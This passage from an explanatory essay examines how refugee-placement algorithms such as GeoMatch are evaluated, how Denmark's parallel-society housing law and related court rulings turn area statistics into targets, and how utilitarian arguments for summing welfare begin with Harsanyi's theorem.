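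The 15 per cent figure comes from counting people who had jobs, but the 26 per cent figure is an estimate from the models used to choose the placements, because nobody could observe how refugees would have done in cantons where they never lived.

### The winner's curse

Using the same model to choose placements and to judge them can show gains that don't exist, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a refugee has a 50 per cent chance of a job in each of three towns, but a model with small random errors predicts 44, 49 and 58 per cent. The optimiser picks the third town because the model overestimates the chance there by eight points, and judging the placement with the same model counts those eight points as a gain. Over thousands of people, such errors add up to a large predicted gain.

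One common remedy is to split the records, using one part to choose placements and the other to train a separate model that evaluates them. This works when the errors are random, because the two models will usually make different errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this remedy can fail when both models have the same bias.

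They give an example with two towns, A and B, in which nearly all past refugees went to B. A trait such as schooling helps people equally in both towns, but too few people went to A for the records to show whether it helps everywhere or only in B. Like most modern prediction methods, the model uses regularisation, which pulls its estimates towards zero unless the data strongly support them. It therefore attributes half of schooling's benefit to a general effect and half to an effect specific to B.

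In this example, x measures a person's schooling relative to the average. The person's true outcome is bx in either town, but the model predicts bx in B and only half of that in A. When schooling is below average, x is negative, so the model predicts a better outcome in A and the optimiser sends the person there. If x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this predicted but unreal gain averages b ÷ (2√(2π)), or about 0.2b per person. Splitting the records doesn't help, because each part contains few people in A and leads to the same mistake. The model can also pass a standard accuracy test, because almost everyone in the test data is in B.

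Bastani and her co-authors then simulated the American placement problem, with 43 locations and refugees whose traits followed the published statistics. Each person's chance of a job was the average of a personal score and a location score. A given location therefore affected everyone's chances equally, so no assignment that filled every slot could beat a lottery. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees, optimised the placement of another 1,000, and repeated the evaluation 250 times. With the type of model and evaluation used in 2018, the reported gain in employment was around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero. Published claims of employment gains from refugee matching range from 22 to 75 per cent.

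The problem extends well beyond refugees. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. All but two measured that improvement with a model's predictions, and 35 used exactly the same model that they had used to optimise the decision.

Their simulation shows that this kind of backtest can show a large gain whether or not there is one. They note that this doesn't prove the refugee algorithms ineffective. The 60 per cent figure also isn't an estimate of how much the 2018 results were inflated, because the size of the bias varied with the type of model and the set-up of the simulation.

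### The reply

The critics shared their objections with GeoMatch's developers before publishing them. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by re-estimating the American gains with methods that use people's actual outcomes.

The simplest of these is inverse probability weighting. Suppose a town received 2 per cent of all refugees, more or less at random. About 2 per cent of the people the algorithm would have sent there went there anyway, and their job records show how those placements turned out. The method counts each of them as 50 people, to stand in for those who went elsewhere. It doesn't need a model that predicts people's outcomes, but its estimate can depend on a handful of people.

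An augmented version starts from the model's predictions and uses the same lucky matches to correct them:

estimated employment = average of [m(g) + match × (y − m(g)) ÷ π]

Here m(g) is the model's prediction for a person in the place the algorithm chose, y is whether that person found work, and π is the probability that the old procedure would have sent them there. "Match" is 1 for people who went to that place and 0 for everyone else. If the model's predictions are too high, the matched people find work less often than predicted, which lowers the estimate.

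Using the same data, models and assignments as in 2018, the reply gives these gains over an actual employment rate of 33.7 per cent:

| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 13.2 | Not given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented weighting with location-specific rates | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

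They repeated the exercise with newer models, different ways of estimating the probabilities, and small locations pooled together. Across all the variants, the thirty corrected estimates range from 1.6 to 20.7 points, though six of the intervals extend below zero. The estimates mostly reuse the same refugees, so they provide much less evidence than thirty separate studies would.

In their reply, Bansak and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. They suggest that their models may have understated the differences between places, in which case the real gain could exceed the predicted one. Their estimates make it unlikely that the whole American gain was an illusion, provided the old placements were close to random, as they argue from their own checks and conversations with the agency. But with an interval from 1 to 21 points, the size of the gain remains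 very uncertain. The reply covers only the American data, so the rise from 15 to 26 per cent in Switzerland still depends on the original method.

### How the Swiss trial worked

A randomised trial avoids the problem because it compares people who lived in the places being studied. Between January 2020 and June 2023, the SEM's software randomly divided eligible cases into two groups as officers entered them. For one group, GeoMatch recommended a canton. For the other, the software drew one at random from the available slots, which is roughly how the SEM normally places people with no special claim to a particular canton.

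The trial was open only to these "free" cases, which made up about a third of the adults the SEM was allocating under its fast-track procedure. Everyone in the trial already had refugee status or subsidiary protection, which is for people who don't qualify as refugees but still need protection. The analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete records, which include 2,156 adults. Their average age on arrival was 28, 84 per cent were men, and more than half came from Afghanistan. The results may not apply to large families or older refugees.

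The trial used mirrored quotas. The researchers split each canton's places for each nationality group into two identical sets. If Zurich had ten places for Afghans, five were for GeoMatch's cases and five for the comparison group. Without this rule, GeoMatch could have filled the cantons with the most jobs and left the others to the comparison group. Any difference in employment therefore had to come from who went to which canton. The quotas prevented competition for places but not for jobs, so a refugee in one group could still have taken a job that someone in the other group would have got.

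The trial was also double-blind, so neither the officers nor the refugees knew how the software had picked the canton. An officer who distrusted computers couldn't treat GeoMatch's recommendations differently, and a refugee couldn't be encouraged or put off by knowing that an algorithm had chosen.

### What the trial found

The main outcome was the share of months in the first three years that a case's adults spent in work.

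| Cases placed in | Number of cases | Comparison group | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 2,000 | 22.3% | +2.2 | 0.05 to 4.33 |
| 2021–2023 | 1,709 | 22.0% | +2.7 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| 2022–2023 | 1,212 | 22.3% | +3.9 | 1.1 to 6.7 |

An increase of 2.2 points means about 0.8 months of extra work over three years, a tenth more than the comparison group had. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, it means about 1.4 months. The trial is better evidence that the algorithm helped than of how much it helped. The overall result is only just statistically significant, and when the researchers counted individual adults instead of cases, the confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.0 points.

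The gap was close to zero at first but widened with time. By the 36th month, at least one adult was working in 47.7 per cent of the comparison cases, and the share was 5.2 percentage points higher for GeoMatch's cases (with an interval from 1.1 to 9.2). The researchers hadn't named this measure in the analysis plan they registered in March 2023, before they received the employment data.

GeoMatch also raised the share of cases in which an adult kept a single job for at least six months by 5.6 percentage points, from 40 per cent among the comparison cases. It raised the share with an open-ended contract by 4.5 points. The effect on whether anyone in the case had worked at all was smaller and could have been due to chance. Better matching seems to have led to steadier work more than it found jobs for people who would otherwise not have worked.

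For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The models were trained on data from before the pandemic, when refugees often found their first jobs in hotels and restaurants, many of which then closed or stopped hiring. In both periods, GeoMatch assigned people to cantons that ranked near the top of the 26 predictions made for each person. Among those cantons, a higher rank was associated with more employment after the pandemic but not during it.

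The researchers hadn't planned to compare the two periods, so they may have noticed a chance pattern and explained it afterwards. However, they had warned in their plan that the pandemic might weaken the models, and the change in the rankings fits that explanation. The difference between the periods was 4.6 points, with a p-value of 0.039 after adjusting for people's characteristics and 0.070 without adjustment.

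The pandemic also showed a drawback of choosing a long-term outcome. The SEM retrained the models roughly every quarter, but the full three-year record of someone placed in early 2020 wasn't available until 2023. American tools that count jobs after 90 days can respond much faster to a change in the labour market, though they rely on the crude proxy described earlier.

### Costs and missing information

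If the effect is real, the tool costs little compared with its financial benefits. Bansak and colleagues assume that running it costs 50 Swiss francs per adult, and that each extra month of work saves or earns the government 1,950 francs, mostly through lower support payments. They estimate 0.70 extra months of work per adult over three years, which is worth 27 times the cost. This leaves out the cost of developing the software. It also relies on the individual-level estimate, whose interval includes zero, so the true return could be anywhere from nothing to about double the estimated return.

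They compare the result with Denmark, where an extra 430 hours of language teaching raised employment by an average of 4.2 percentage points over 18 years. The tool costs far less, but they don't claim it could replace the teaching, and refugees still need the language wherever they live.

The people who developed GeoMatch also led the trial and analysed its results. They report that the Swiss government did not pay them. The computerised draw, the official job records and the registered plan limited their ability to influence the outcome. But the report is a preprint, the data are restricted, and the researchers plan to release their code only on publication. No independent team has repeated the trial yet.

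Swiss placement doesn't normally consider refugees' preferences, and neither did GeoMatch. Stanford University's ethics board waived informed consent because the trial was part of routine administration and used existing records. The waiver is easier to defend because the trial compared two ways of assigning people who couldn't have chosen their canton anyway. But it meant that the refugees didn't know they were in an experiment that would affect where they lived for years.

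No one measured their happiness either. Moves between cantons might have given some indication of satisfaction. In about 5 per cent of comparison cases, someone was living outside the original canton within three years, with no clear difference between the groups. But the law restricts such moves, so the low figure is weak evidence of whether people wanted to stay.

### Why the backtest and the trial can't be compared directly

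The table compares the backtest with the closest measure from the trial, the employment of individual adults about three years on. The gap between the 73 per cent rise in the backtest and the 10 per cent rise in the trial does not necessarily mean that most of the expected gain disappeared.

| | 2018 backtest | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the result | A model's predictions | Employment records |
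| People | Arrivals of 2013 with subsidiary protection | Free cases placed in 2020–2023 |
| Employed without the algorithm | 15% | 44.8% |
| Gain | 11 points | 4.6 points (interval 0.8 to 8.5) |
| Nationality quotas | None | Yes |
| Order of placement | Whole cohort at once | One case at a time |

Much of the contrast comes from the different starting points. A gain of 11 percentage points is a 73 per cent rise from 15 per cent, but a 25 per cent rise from 44.8 per cent. The trial's gain in percentage points is a little under half of the backtest's.

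GeoMatch was also more constrained in the trial than in the backtest. In the backtest, it could send more members of a nationality to cantons where they had compatriots or already spoke the language. Earlier Swiss research found that living on the side of the French–German language border where their language is spoken more than doubles refugees' employment over five years. The trial's quotas largely ruled out such gains because each nationality had to be spread across the cantons in fixed proportions. The model also had fewer details about each person and could use only half the slots, because the comparison group had the rest.

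These differences could explain the whole gap, or the winner's curse could explain part of it, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. A fairer check compares the deployed models' predictions with the results. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months worked, and the actual gain was 3.9. During the pandemic they also predicted a gain, but it didn't appear. So the models didn't overestimate the gain in normal conditions, but their predictions couldn't show that conditions had changed.

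### Counterfactual harm

An assignment that raises the average can leave some people worse off than the old procedure would have. In the example with three slots, Carl's chance averages 0.50 under a lottery and falls to 0.35 under the assignment with the highest total. Ana's chance rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and Ben's from 0.40 to 0.70. If older refugees tended to have scores like Carl's, they would do worse as a group than under a lottery, even if every prediction were correct.

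Wrong predictions can lower even the total. Suppose Ana's true chance in Centre is 0.45 instead of 0.75. The optimiser still sends her there and predicts a total of 1.80, but the true total is 1.50. An officer who had sent Ana to South, Ben to North and Carl to Centre would have achieved 1.70. Lee and colleagues call an algorithm harmful to a pool of refugees if fewer of them would have found work under it than under the old procedure. Because this definition applies to the pool's total, Carl's loss alone doesn't count as harm.

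They measured how often this happens in simulated pools of 100 refugees and ten American states. They gave the algorithm predictions that were 60 per cent too high in half the states and 60 per cent too low in the others. To simulate the old procedure, they started from the best possible placements and shuffled some or all of them. The table shows the percentage of pools that the algorithm harmed.

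| Placements shuffled in the old procedure | Perfect predictions | Bad predictions | Bad predictions, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75 | 69.2 |
| Half | 13.6 | 41 | 33.9 |
| All | 6 | 15.6 | 16.0 |

The damage a bad model does depends on what it replaces. If skilled officers already place people well, the model will often do worse than they did. It harmed about one pool in six when compared with completely shuffled placements. Even perfect predictions harmed some pools, because predictions are only probabilities and some people happened to find work in unpromising places under the old procedure.

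The correction in the last column relies on the fact that an algorithm couldn't have reduced the number of jobs if it had left everyone who found work where they were and moved only the others. Lee and colleagues calculate the smallest changes to the predictions that would have made the algorithm do this in past pools, then train a second model to make similar changes for new ones. Avoiding a loss of jobs is guaranteed only in hindsight, since nobody knows in advance who will find work. For new pools the improvement was modest, and it disappeared when the old placements were random, as they nearly are for free cases in Switzerland.

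The simulated errors were severe, so these percentages don't estimate how often real tools do harm. Any harm in the Swiss trial most likely occurred during the pandemic years, but the estimates for those years are too imprecise to show whether there was any.

Researchers also can't tell from the trial which refugees, if any, were worse off under GeoMatch. Across nearly the whole range of outcomes, from no work to continuous work, GeoMatch's group did at least as well as the comparison group. Bansak and colleagues argue that a refugee who knew nothing about her own circumstances would therefore have reason to prefer the algorithm. But the distribution of outcomes stays the same if one person gains a job and another loses an identical one, so some refugees may have worked less because GeoMatch chose their canton, with no way of knowing it.

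## Moving people to improve an area's figures

GeoMatch adds up predictions for individual people, but many welfare indices, including Bhutan's, report scores for areas. An official judged on an area's average can raise it by changing who lives there, even if nobody's life improves.

### How two averages can rise while the total falls

Suppose region A has three people with welfare scores of 8, 7 and 5, and region B has two people with scores of 4 and 3. The person who scores 5 moves to B, where her score drops to 4.5.

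| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average in A | 6.67 | 7.50 |
| Average in B | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Average of the two regional averages | 5.08 | 5.67 |
| Lower of the two regional averages | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Total for all five people | 27 | 26.5 |
| Average for all five people | 5.4 | 5.3 |

Four people are as well off as before and one is worse off, yet both regions can report a higher average because the mix of people in each has changed. Statisticians call this composition effect the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the American comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states.

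When someone with score s leaves an area of n people whose average is m, the average of those who remain is m + (m − s) ÷ (n − 1). When someone who will score t joins an area of k people whose average is q, the new average is q + (t − q) ÷ (k + 1). Both averages therefore rise whenever s is below m and t is above q. Neither condition depends on how t compares with s, so both averages can rise whether the move helps or harms the person. In the example, her score could fall to 3.6 and both averages would still rise.

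A government that maximised the average of its regional scores would approve of this move, as would one that applied maximin to regions to protect the worst-off. Weighting each region by its population solves the problem, because the weighted average is the average over everyone, which the move lowers.

Even an average over everyone can mislead if people drop out of the count. If the person with a score of 3 leaves the country, or becomes homeless and the survey team can't find him, the average rises from 5.4 to 6. The total is harder to improve this way, since it falls from 27 to 24, but it would rise if the country admitted anyone with a score above zero. One remedy is to list the people affected before making a decision and keep counting all of them afterwards, wherever they live. That still leaves out anyone the policy prevented from arriving.

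The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing of British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later put what is now called Goodhart's law more simply: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The share of residents without work is a useful guide to conditions on an estate as long as nobody gains by changing it. A landlord who stands to lose buildings if the share stays too high can lower it by helping tenants find jobs or by letting flats to people who already have them. Both can produce the same figure, but the second is usually quicker.

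### Denmark's list of "parallel societies"

Danish landlords have been in roughly this position since 2018. Non-profit associations own Denmark's social housing and let it at below-market rents to people on a waiting list, which anyone aged 15 or over can join. The law sorts large estates into categories using statistics about their residents, and if an estate falls into the worst category, the association must change the estate itself. The table gives the social criteria in the current Act, as published by Retsinformation (2026), Denmark's official legal database.

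| Residents | Vulnerable area | Prevention area |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–64 and neither working nor studying | Over 40% | Over 30% |
| Convicted under the criminal code or the weapons or drugs laws | At least 3 times the national share | At least 2 times the national share |
| Aged 30–59 with no education beyond basic schooling | Over 60% | Over 60% |
| Average gross income | Under 55% of the region's average | Under 65% of the region's average |

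An estate that meets two of the four criteria in the middle column is a "vulnerable area". A vulnerable area where more than half of residents are "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries" is a "parallel society", which the law called a "ghetto" until 2021. After five years in that category, it becomes a "transformation area". An estate is a "prevention area", a category added in 2021, if more than 30 per cent of its residents are non-Western and it meets two of the looser criteria. The rules cover estates with at least 1,000 residents, and the minister publishes the lists every year on 1 December.

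"Western" countries are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the members of the EU and nine other European states, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. Every other country is non-Western. Descendants are people born in Denmark who don't have a parent who is both Danish and born there. The term also covers some people whose parents meet both conditions but have kept a foreign nationality.

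Tenants can lower an estate's unemployment figure by finding work, but they can't change where their parents were born, and becoming a Danish citizen doesn't remove them from the non-Western share. That share changes mainly when people move in or out, though it can also fall over a generation as Danish-born citizens have children who aren't counted in it. Anews' *‘Nothing but injustice’* (2026) describes Ezzedine Azzam, who came from Syria nearly thirty years ago and is now a Danish citizen and a grandfather. He has no criminal record, but he still counts towards the non-Western share on his estate in Aarhus and may lose his home there.

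### What the 40 per cent means

The official order, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om fysisk forandring af hårde ghettoområder*, requires housing associations to reduce the share of social family homes in a transformation area to at most 40 per cent by 2030. Oelofse (2025), in *Denmark's 'ghetto law' faces scrutiny after EU court ruling*, instead writes that they must cut social housing by 40 per cent. On an estate of 1,000 homes, 800 of them social family homes, a 40 per cent cut would leave 480. If the total stays at 1,000, the actual rule allows only 400.

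But the total doesn't have to stay the same. The order lets associations reach the target by building private homes, selling or demolishing family homes, or converting them into housing for students or the elderly. According to *Notat om forståelse af begrebet erhvervsareal* (2018), a note the Danish housing agency, Trafik-, Bygge- og Boligstyrelsen, wrote while the bill was before parliament, each 75 square metres of business space also counts as one home.

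| Change | Social family homes left | Homes counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell or convert 400 family homes | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |
| Build 1,000 private homes | 800 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Add 75,000 m² of business space | 800 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Demolish 667 family homes | 133 | 333 | 40% |

The last row assumes that demolished homes drop out of the total. Under the order's planning template, associations can count changes from 2010 onwards, so each demolished home may count for more towards the target. An estate with spare land and willing investors could reach 40 per cent without evicting anyone. *When Context Disappears* (Atalay, 2026), a critique of the law, describes the rule as a reduction of at least 60 per cent in non-profit family homes, but this is true only if the estate starts with no other homes and its total doesn't change.

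In practice many people do have to leave. Atalay notes that the plans for both estates in the EU court case relied on sales. A tenant in a building due for sale could stay only by meeting the council's conditions. On the Slagelse estate, these could include a certain level of income and no criminal offence by the tenant or their partner in the past six months. Greco explains in *Access to Public Housing in Denmark Before the CJEU* that when tenants lose their homes, councils must offer them another one and pay the costs.

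The minister can exempt some estates from the 40 per cent limit, such as those with fewer than 2,100 residents and less crime than the law's threshold. If an association sends no acceptable plan or doesn't carry out the one it has, the minister can order it to wind up the estate, after which social housing may make up at most 25 per cent of the area.

The law also controls who moves in. In a vulnerable area, councils may not normally give a vacant flat to a household if any member has been on cash benefits for six months in a row, draws a disability pension, or is neither a student nor a citizen of an EU or associated country. But if a council judges that it has no vacancy elsewhere, it must offer the household one on the estate. Associations must let other vacant family homes by criteria such as employment and education, which the council sets to "strengthen the composition of residents",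 in the words of the Act. Turning away a disabled pensioner keeps the estate's average income from falling without increasing the pensioner's income.

### Why the list got shorter

The list of parallel societies shrank from 29 estates in 2018 to five in 2025, according to Danish government figures in CBS News' *Top Denmark court upholds law allowing eviction of "non-Western" residents from "ghettos"*. Some of the fall may come from tenants finding work or finishing their education, and some from changes in who lives there. The count of estates can't show how much is due to each.

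A very small change can take an estate near a threshold off the list. Suppose 1,010 of an estate's 2,000 residents are non-Western, a share of 50.5 per cent. If 20 of them leave, the share falls to exactly half (990 of 1,980), and the law requires more than half. Jyllands-Posten's *Marginaler skubber boligområder af omstridt ghettoliste*, a Danish newspaper report, found that small changes among residents had taken three estates off the list in December 2022. One was Tingbjerg, a large estate in Copenhagen, where the news prompted celebrations at city hall. Leaving the list also restarts the five-year count, because an estate becomes a transformation area only if it has met the conditions for the past five years. BL (2024), the federation of Danish social housing associations, explains that some of the rules for transformation areas continue to apply for a period after an estate leaves that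 category.

The average income of an estate can also rise without any tenant earning more. If 1,000 taxpayers on an estate earn an average of 200,000 kroner and the regional average is 400,000, the estate's average is 50 per cent of the region's, below the limit of 55 per cent. If the association then sells some flats, and 150 buyers who earn the regional average replace 150 tenants on the estate's average income, the estate's average rises to 230,000 kroner, or 57.5 per cent. The buyers count because the law defines the area by what social housing associations owned in 2010, so a building stays in the statistics after it is sold. Without that provision, associations could have changed the figures just by selling the buildings with the poorest tenants.

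The clearest case of a landlord acting to avoid a label is Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, north of Copenhagen. In early 2020 the housing association Boliggården ended 91 leases so that it could renovate the buildings, and offered the tenants homes elsewhere. Boursorama's *Au Danemark, la Cour suprême examine une plainte pour discrimination* reports that it wanted to keep the estate from becoming a "hard ghetto", the old name for a transformation area. Boliggården was acting in anticipation of the duty to reduce family housing, which didn't yet apply to the estate.

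Most estimates of how many people the law affects come from its opponents. Tenants' groups expect that about 11,000 people will have to leave their homes by 2030. Ara's *EU justice strikes against Denmark's "anti-ghetto law"* (2025) puts the number of demolished homes at more than 1,000, while the tenants' organisation LLO, quoted by CBS News, estimates several thousand. Ara also reports that 60 per cent of the residents of Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen had to move. One of them, a retired woman, said she had felt very safe there despite the social problems.

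### The case for changing who lives there

The Danish government aims to break up areas where many people are out of work and crime is high, and which it believes are cut off from the rest of society. It doesn't see changing their population as a trick to improve the figures. In 2021 Kaare Dybvad Bek, then housing minister, called these areas "a structural threat to our welfare society" and said the policy rested on facts, not gut feeling. Concentrating disadvantaged people in one place could be harmful in itself, for example if children on an estate meet few adults with jobs, or if a gang can recruit more easily because many poor teenagers live close together. Dispersing people might then help both those who leave and those who stay.

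If mixed neighbourhoods are the goal, a change in who lives there is the intended result. Critics who call every such change manipulation assume that the list was meant to measure how residents are doing, but the law's supporters also use it that way. Joachim B. Olsen, a former member of parliament, told CBS News that incomes, employment and education in these areas had risen, and that the positives outweighed the negatives. Those figures could have risen even if every original tenant had moved away and was still as poor as before.

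Claus Bech-Danielsen, a professor at Aalborg University, told Ara that "the medicine works, but it also has side effects", referring to the frustration of people who have to move. Finding out whether those people, and not just the estate, end up better off would require following them to their new addresses and comparing their jobs, incomes and health with those of similar tenants who didn't have to leave.

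Comparing estates just above and just below the law's thresholds may not isolate its effect, because landlords such as Boliggården have a reason to push their estates below the line. An estate with a non-Western share of 51 per cent faces the duty to rebuild, while an otherwise similar one at 49 per cent does not. The estates just under 50 per cent may therefore be those with the most determined managers, and a comparison would confuse the effect of the law with the effect of good or ruthless management.

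### The EU court's ruling

Tenants on two estates, Mjølnerparken and Slagelse's Ringparken, went to court when they lost or stood to lose their leases. They argued that the law broke a 2000 EU directive banning racial and ethnic discrimination in housing and other areas. A Danish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to apply the directive, and the judges replied on 18 December 2025 in case C-417/23. The EU court's press release on the judgment, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), summarises what they told the Danish court to examine.

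Direct discrimination means treating people less favourably because of their ethnic origin, and governments generally can't justify it. The Danish court therefore had to decide whether the non-Western criterion was based on the ethnic origin of most of the residents. The EU judges said that nationality or country of birth alone doesn't establish a person's ethnic origin, which also involves factors such as language, religion and culture. But they said a category covering many ethnic groups can still be tied to ethnic origin, and the documents behind the law could help show whether this one was.

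The Danish court also had to decide whether residents of transformation areas were worse off than people in comparable places. The obvious comparison is with vulnerable areas, which have similar social problems but a non-Western share of half or less. Residents there are less likely to lose their homes because the duty to rebuild doesn't apply. Olsen defends the law on the grounds that it applies to everyone on an estate, whatever their ethnicity. A tenant of Danish descent can lose her flat too, but partly because of where her neighbours' families came from. She would have been safer on an equally poor estate where no more than half the residents had a non-Western background.

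Advocate General Ćapeta, who gave the court an independent opinion before it ruled, had no doubt that this was direct discrimination. According to *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing*, a commentary on the case, she reasoned that the Danish legislature classed people of more than a hundred nationalities, who have little in common, as non-Western because it saw them all as lacking the characteristics of "Westerners". She considered that perception enough to make the distinction an ethnic one.

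If the Danish court found no direct discrimination, it still had to consider indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. A government can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The EU judges accepted that social cohesion and integration could be legitimate aims, and that states have broad discretion over housing. They asked whether Denmark pursued those aims consistently, given that it did not require rebuilding on estates that differed only in their residents' origins. They also told the Danish court to consider people's right to respect for their homes.

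Atalay notes that the EU judges said integration can't justify treating EU citizens less favourably. This part of the judgment could be particularly awkward for the government, because *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* reports that most of the people affected in these cases were Danish citizens, and therefore EU citizens. A law intended to integrate foreigners would then need some other justification for putting most of these tenants' homes at risk.

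### The Danish Supreme Court's answer

On 23 November 2026, Denmark's Supreme Court rejected seven households' discrimination claims over the Nøjsomhed evictions. It held that the law distinguished people by nationality and country of birth, not by ethnicity. The judges reasoned that the Western and non-Western categories each cover many ethnic groups, and that people of the same ethnicity can belong to either.

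The EU judges had said that nationality and country of birth are not enough to establish ethnic origin. But they had also warned that a category's breadth does not decide the question, and the Danish judges relied heavily on breadth. Anders Svendsen, LLO's chief legal officer, told CBS News that the result slightly surprised his organisation. When a lower court reached the same conclusion in 2022, Nikolaj Nielsen of the Danish Institute for Human Rights warned that this reasoning could make it legitimate to treat ethnic minorities differently as long as the law put them into a large enough group, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Landsret stadfæstede dom i ghetto-sag*.

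Nielsen's objection is strongest when, as here, the group is everyone outside a list of favoured countries. Such a group will always be diverse because it contains most of humanity. The Supreme Court's second point, that people of the same ethnicity can fall into both categories, is better evidence of neutrality, but its strength depends on how common such cases are on Danish estates.

The ruling didn't decide the cases from Slagelse and Mjølnerparken, which the EU court had sent back to Denmark's Eastern High Court. The tenants in those cases may have different evidence, but they now have to argue against the Supreme Court's view that the criterion is neutral. The duty to reach 40 per cent by 2030 remains in force.

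### The right to choose where to live

The Danish cases concerned discrimination and people's existing homes. Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights also protects the choice of where to live. In countries that have ratified it, everyone lawfully present has the right to move around freely and choose their residence. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains a similar right. Neither treaty entitles anyone to a particular home or requires the state to make every district affordable.

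The protocol allows two kinds of restriction. A state may limit anyone's choice of where to live by law if this is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed purposes, such as public safety, the prevention of crime or the protection of other people's rights. It may also impose restrictions in particular areas if the public interest justifies them, and for these the protocol doesn't list purposes or use the word "necessary". A government therefore has more freedom to restrict access to a district than to restrict where a particular person may live, though the person turned away may notice no difference.

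The European Court of Human Rights applied the rule on particular areas to the Rotterdam Act in *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017). Rohiniedevie Garib, a single mother of two on social assistance, was renting a flat in Tarwewijk, one of the designated districts. Her landlord wanted the flat for himself and offered her a larger one in the same district. In 2007 the city refused her a permit for the larger flat because she had lived in the Rotterdam region for less than six years and had no income from work.

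The court's Grand Chamber decided by twelve votes to five that the refusal hadn't violated her right to choose her residence. The majority gave the Dutch authorities wide latitude in social and urban policy. It also pointed to the law's safeguards, including time limits on the designation of districts, a requirement that enough housing be available elsewhere in the region, and exceptions for severe hardship. Nobody suggested that Garib was a troublemaker, but the majority didn't think this entitled her to an exception. The court did not decide whether the law discriminated against poor people, because she had raised that complaint too late.

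Her case also shows how a rule about an area's population can fail to serve its purpose. Garib already lived in Tarwewijk, so moving to another flat there would not have changed the number of residents without work. The refusal could improve the district's figures only if it led her to leave, which would have given another district one more resident on benefits.

Refugees have less freedom to choose where they live, but governments can't place them for just any reason. In the joined cases of *Alo* and *Osso* (2016), the EU Court of Justice considered German rules on where people with subsidiary protection had to live if they received benefits. It held that Germany couldn't impose these rules on them alone in order to spread the cost of benefits across regions. It could do so to help them integrate, if they had more difficulty integrating than other non-EU citizens who were legally resident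 and on benefits. Under this test, a placement tool that improves refugees' own chances of work is easier to defend than one that evens out the figures of the places receiving them.

### Giving an optimiser the same target

The Danish and Dutch laws are fixed rules, not learning algorithms, and neither measures happiness, but they are useful evidence of what people do when an area's figures have consequences. Landlords, councils and ministers took years to respond to the Danish list, and tenants could object at each stage. An optimiser with the same target could immediately search for the easiest way to reach it.

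Imagine that a ministry told an allocation algorithm to minimise the number of estates on the list. Two estates each have 2,000 residents and meet the social criteria. The first has 1,010 non-Western residents and the second has 1,400. The algorithm moves 20 non-Western residents from the first estate to the second.

| | Non-Western share before | Non-Western share after | On the list afterwards |
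|---|---|---|---|
| First estate | 50.5% | 50.0% | No |
| Second estate | 70.0% | 70.3% | Yes |

The list is now half as long, but the country is slightly more segregated, because 20 people moved from a nearly balanced estate to a much less balanced one. Denmark's ban on offering flats in vulnerable areas to most non-EU citizens would block some of these moves, though it wouldn't apply to people such as Azzam who have become citizens. A ministry could add a constraint against moves that make another estate less balanced, but the algorithm would then search for the next easiest way to shorten the list. It might send the 20 people to estates with fewer than 1,000 residents, which the list doesn't cover.

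The ministry would do better to change the objective. It could track the jobs, incomes and health of the 4,000 original residents wherever they moved. Moving 20 people would then improve the score only if someone among the 4,000 became better off. If the ministry also valued mixed neighbourhoods for their own sake, it could add them to the objective as a separate term, and would have to state how much harm to a tenant it would accept for a more balanced estate.

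## The case for maximising total welfare, and the objection that persons are separate

A ministry that follows the same people wherever they move can no longer improve its figures by moving residents around. But if it maximises those people's total welfare, it will still make some of them worse off whenever others gain more. Utilitarians accept this because they hold that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare, and the right action is the one that produces it. The classical utilitarians also believed that welfare consists in pleasure or happiness, but a government can measure welfare differently and still maximise the sum.

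Suppose an official can compel a woman to move to another town, where her welfare would be 3 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. The move would raise the welfare of ten other people by 0.4 points each, or 4 points in all, so total welfare would rise by 1 point.

The most familiar argument for moving her is that everyone counts equally. If the official lets her stay, he treats a point of her welfare as worth more than a point of someone else's. But equal treatment doesn't require adding welfare up, because ranking outcomes by the product of everyone's welfare, or by the welfare of the worst-off person, also treats people equally. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the adding for granted.

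### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi argued for summing welfare across people. His argument concerns prospects, which are choices with uncertain results. One premise is that each person's good follows expected utility theory. Under this theory, each outcome has a number, its utility for that person, and one prospect is better for them than another if its probability-weighted average utility is higher. The numbers come from comparing gambles. Suppose Ann's worst place has a utility of 0 and her best has a utility of 1. If the certainty of living in a particular town is exactly as good for her as a 60 per cent chance of her best place and a 40 per cent chance of her worst, the town's utility for her is 0.6.

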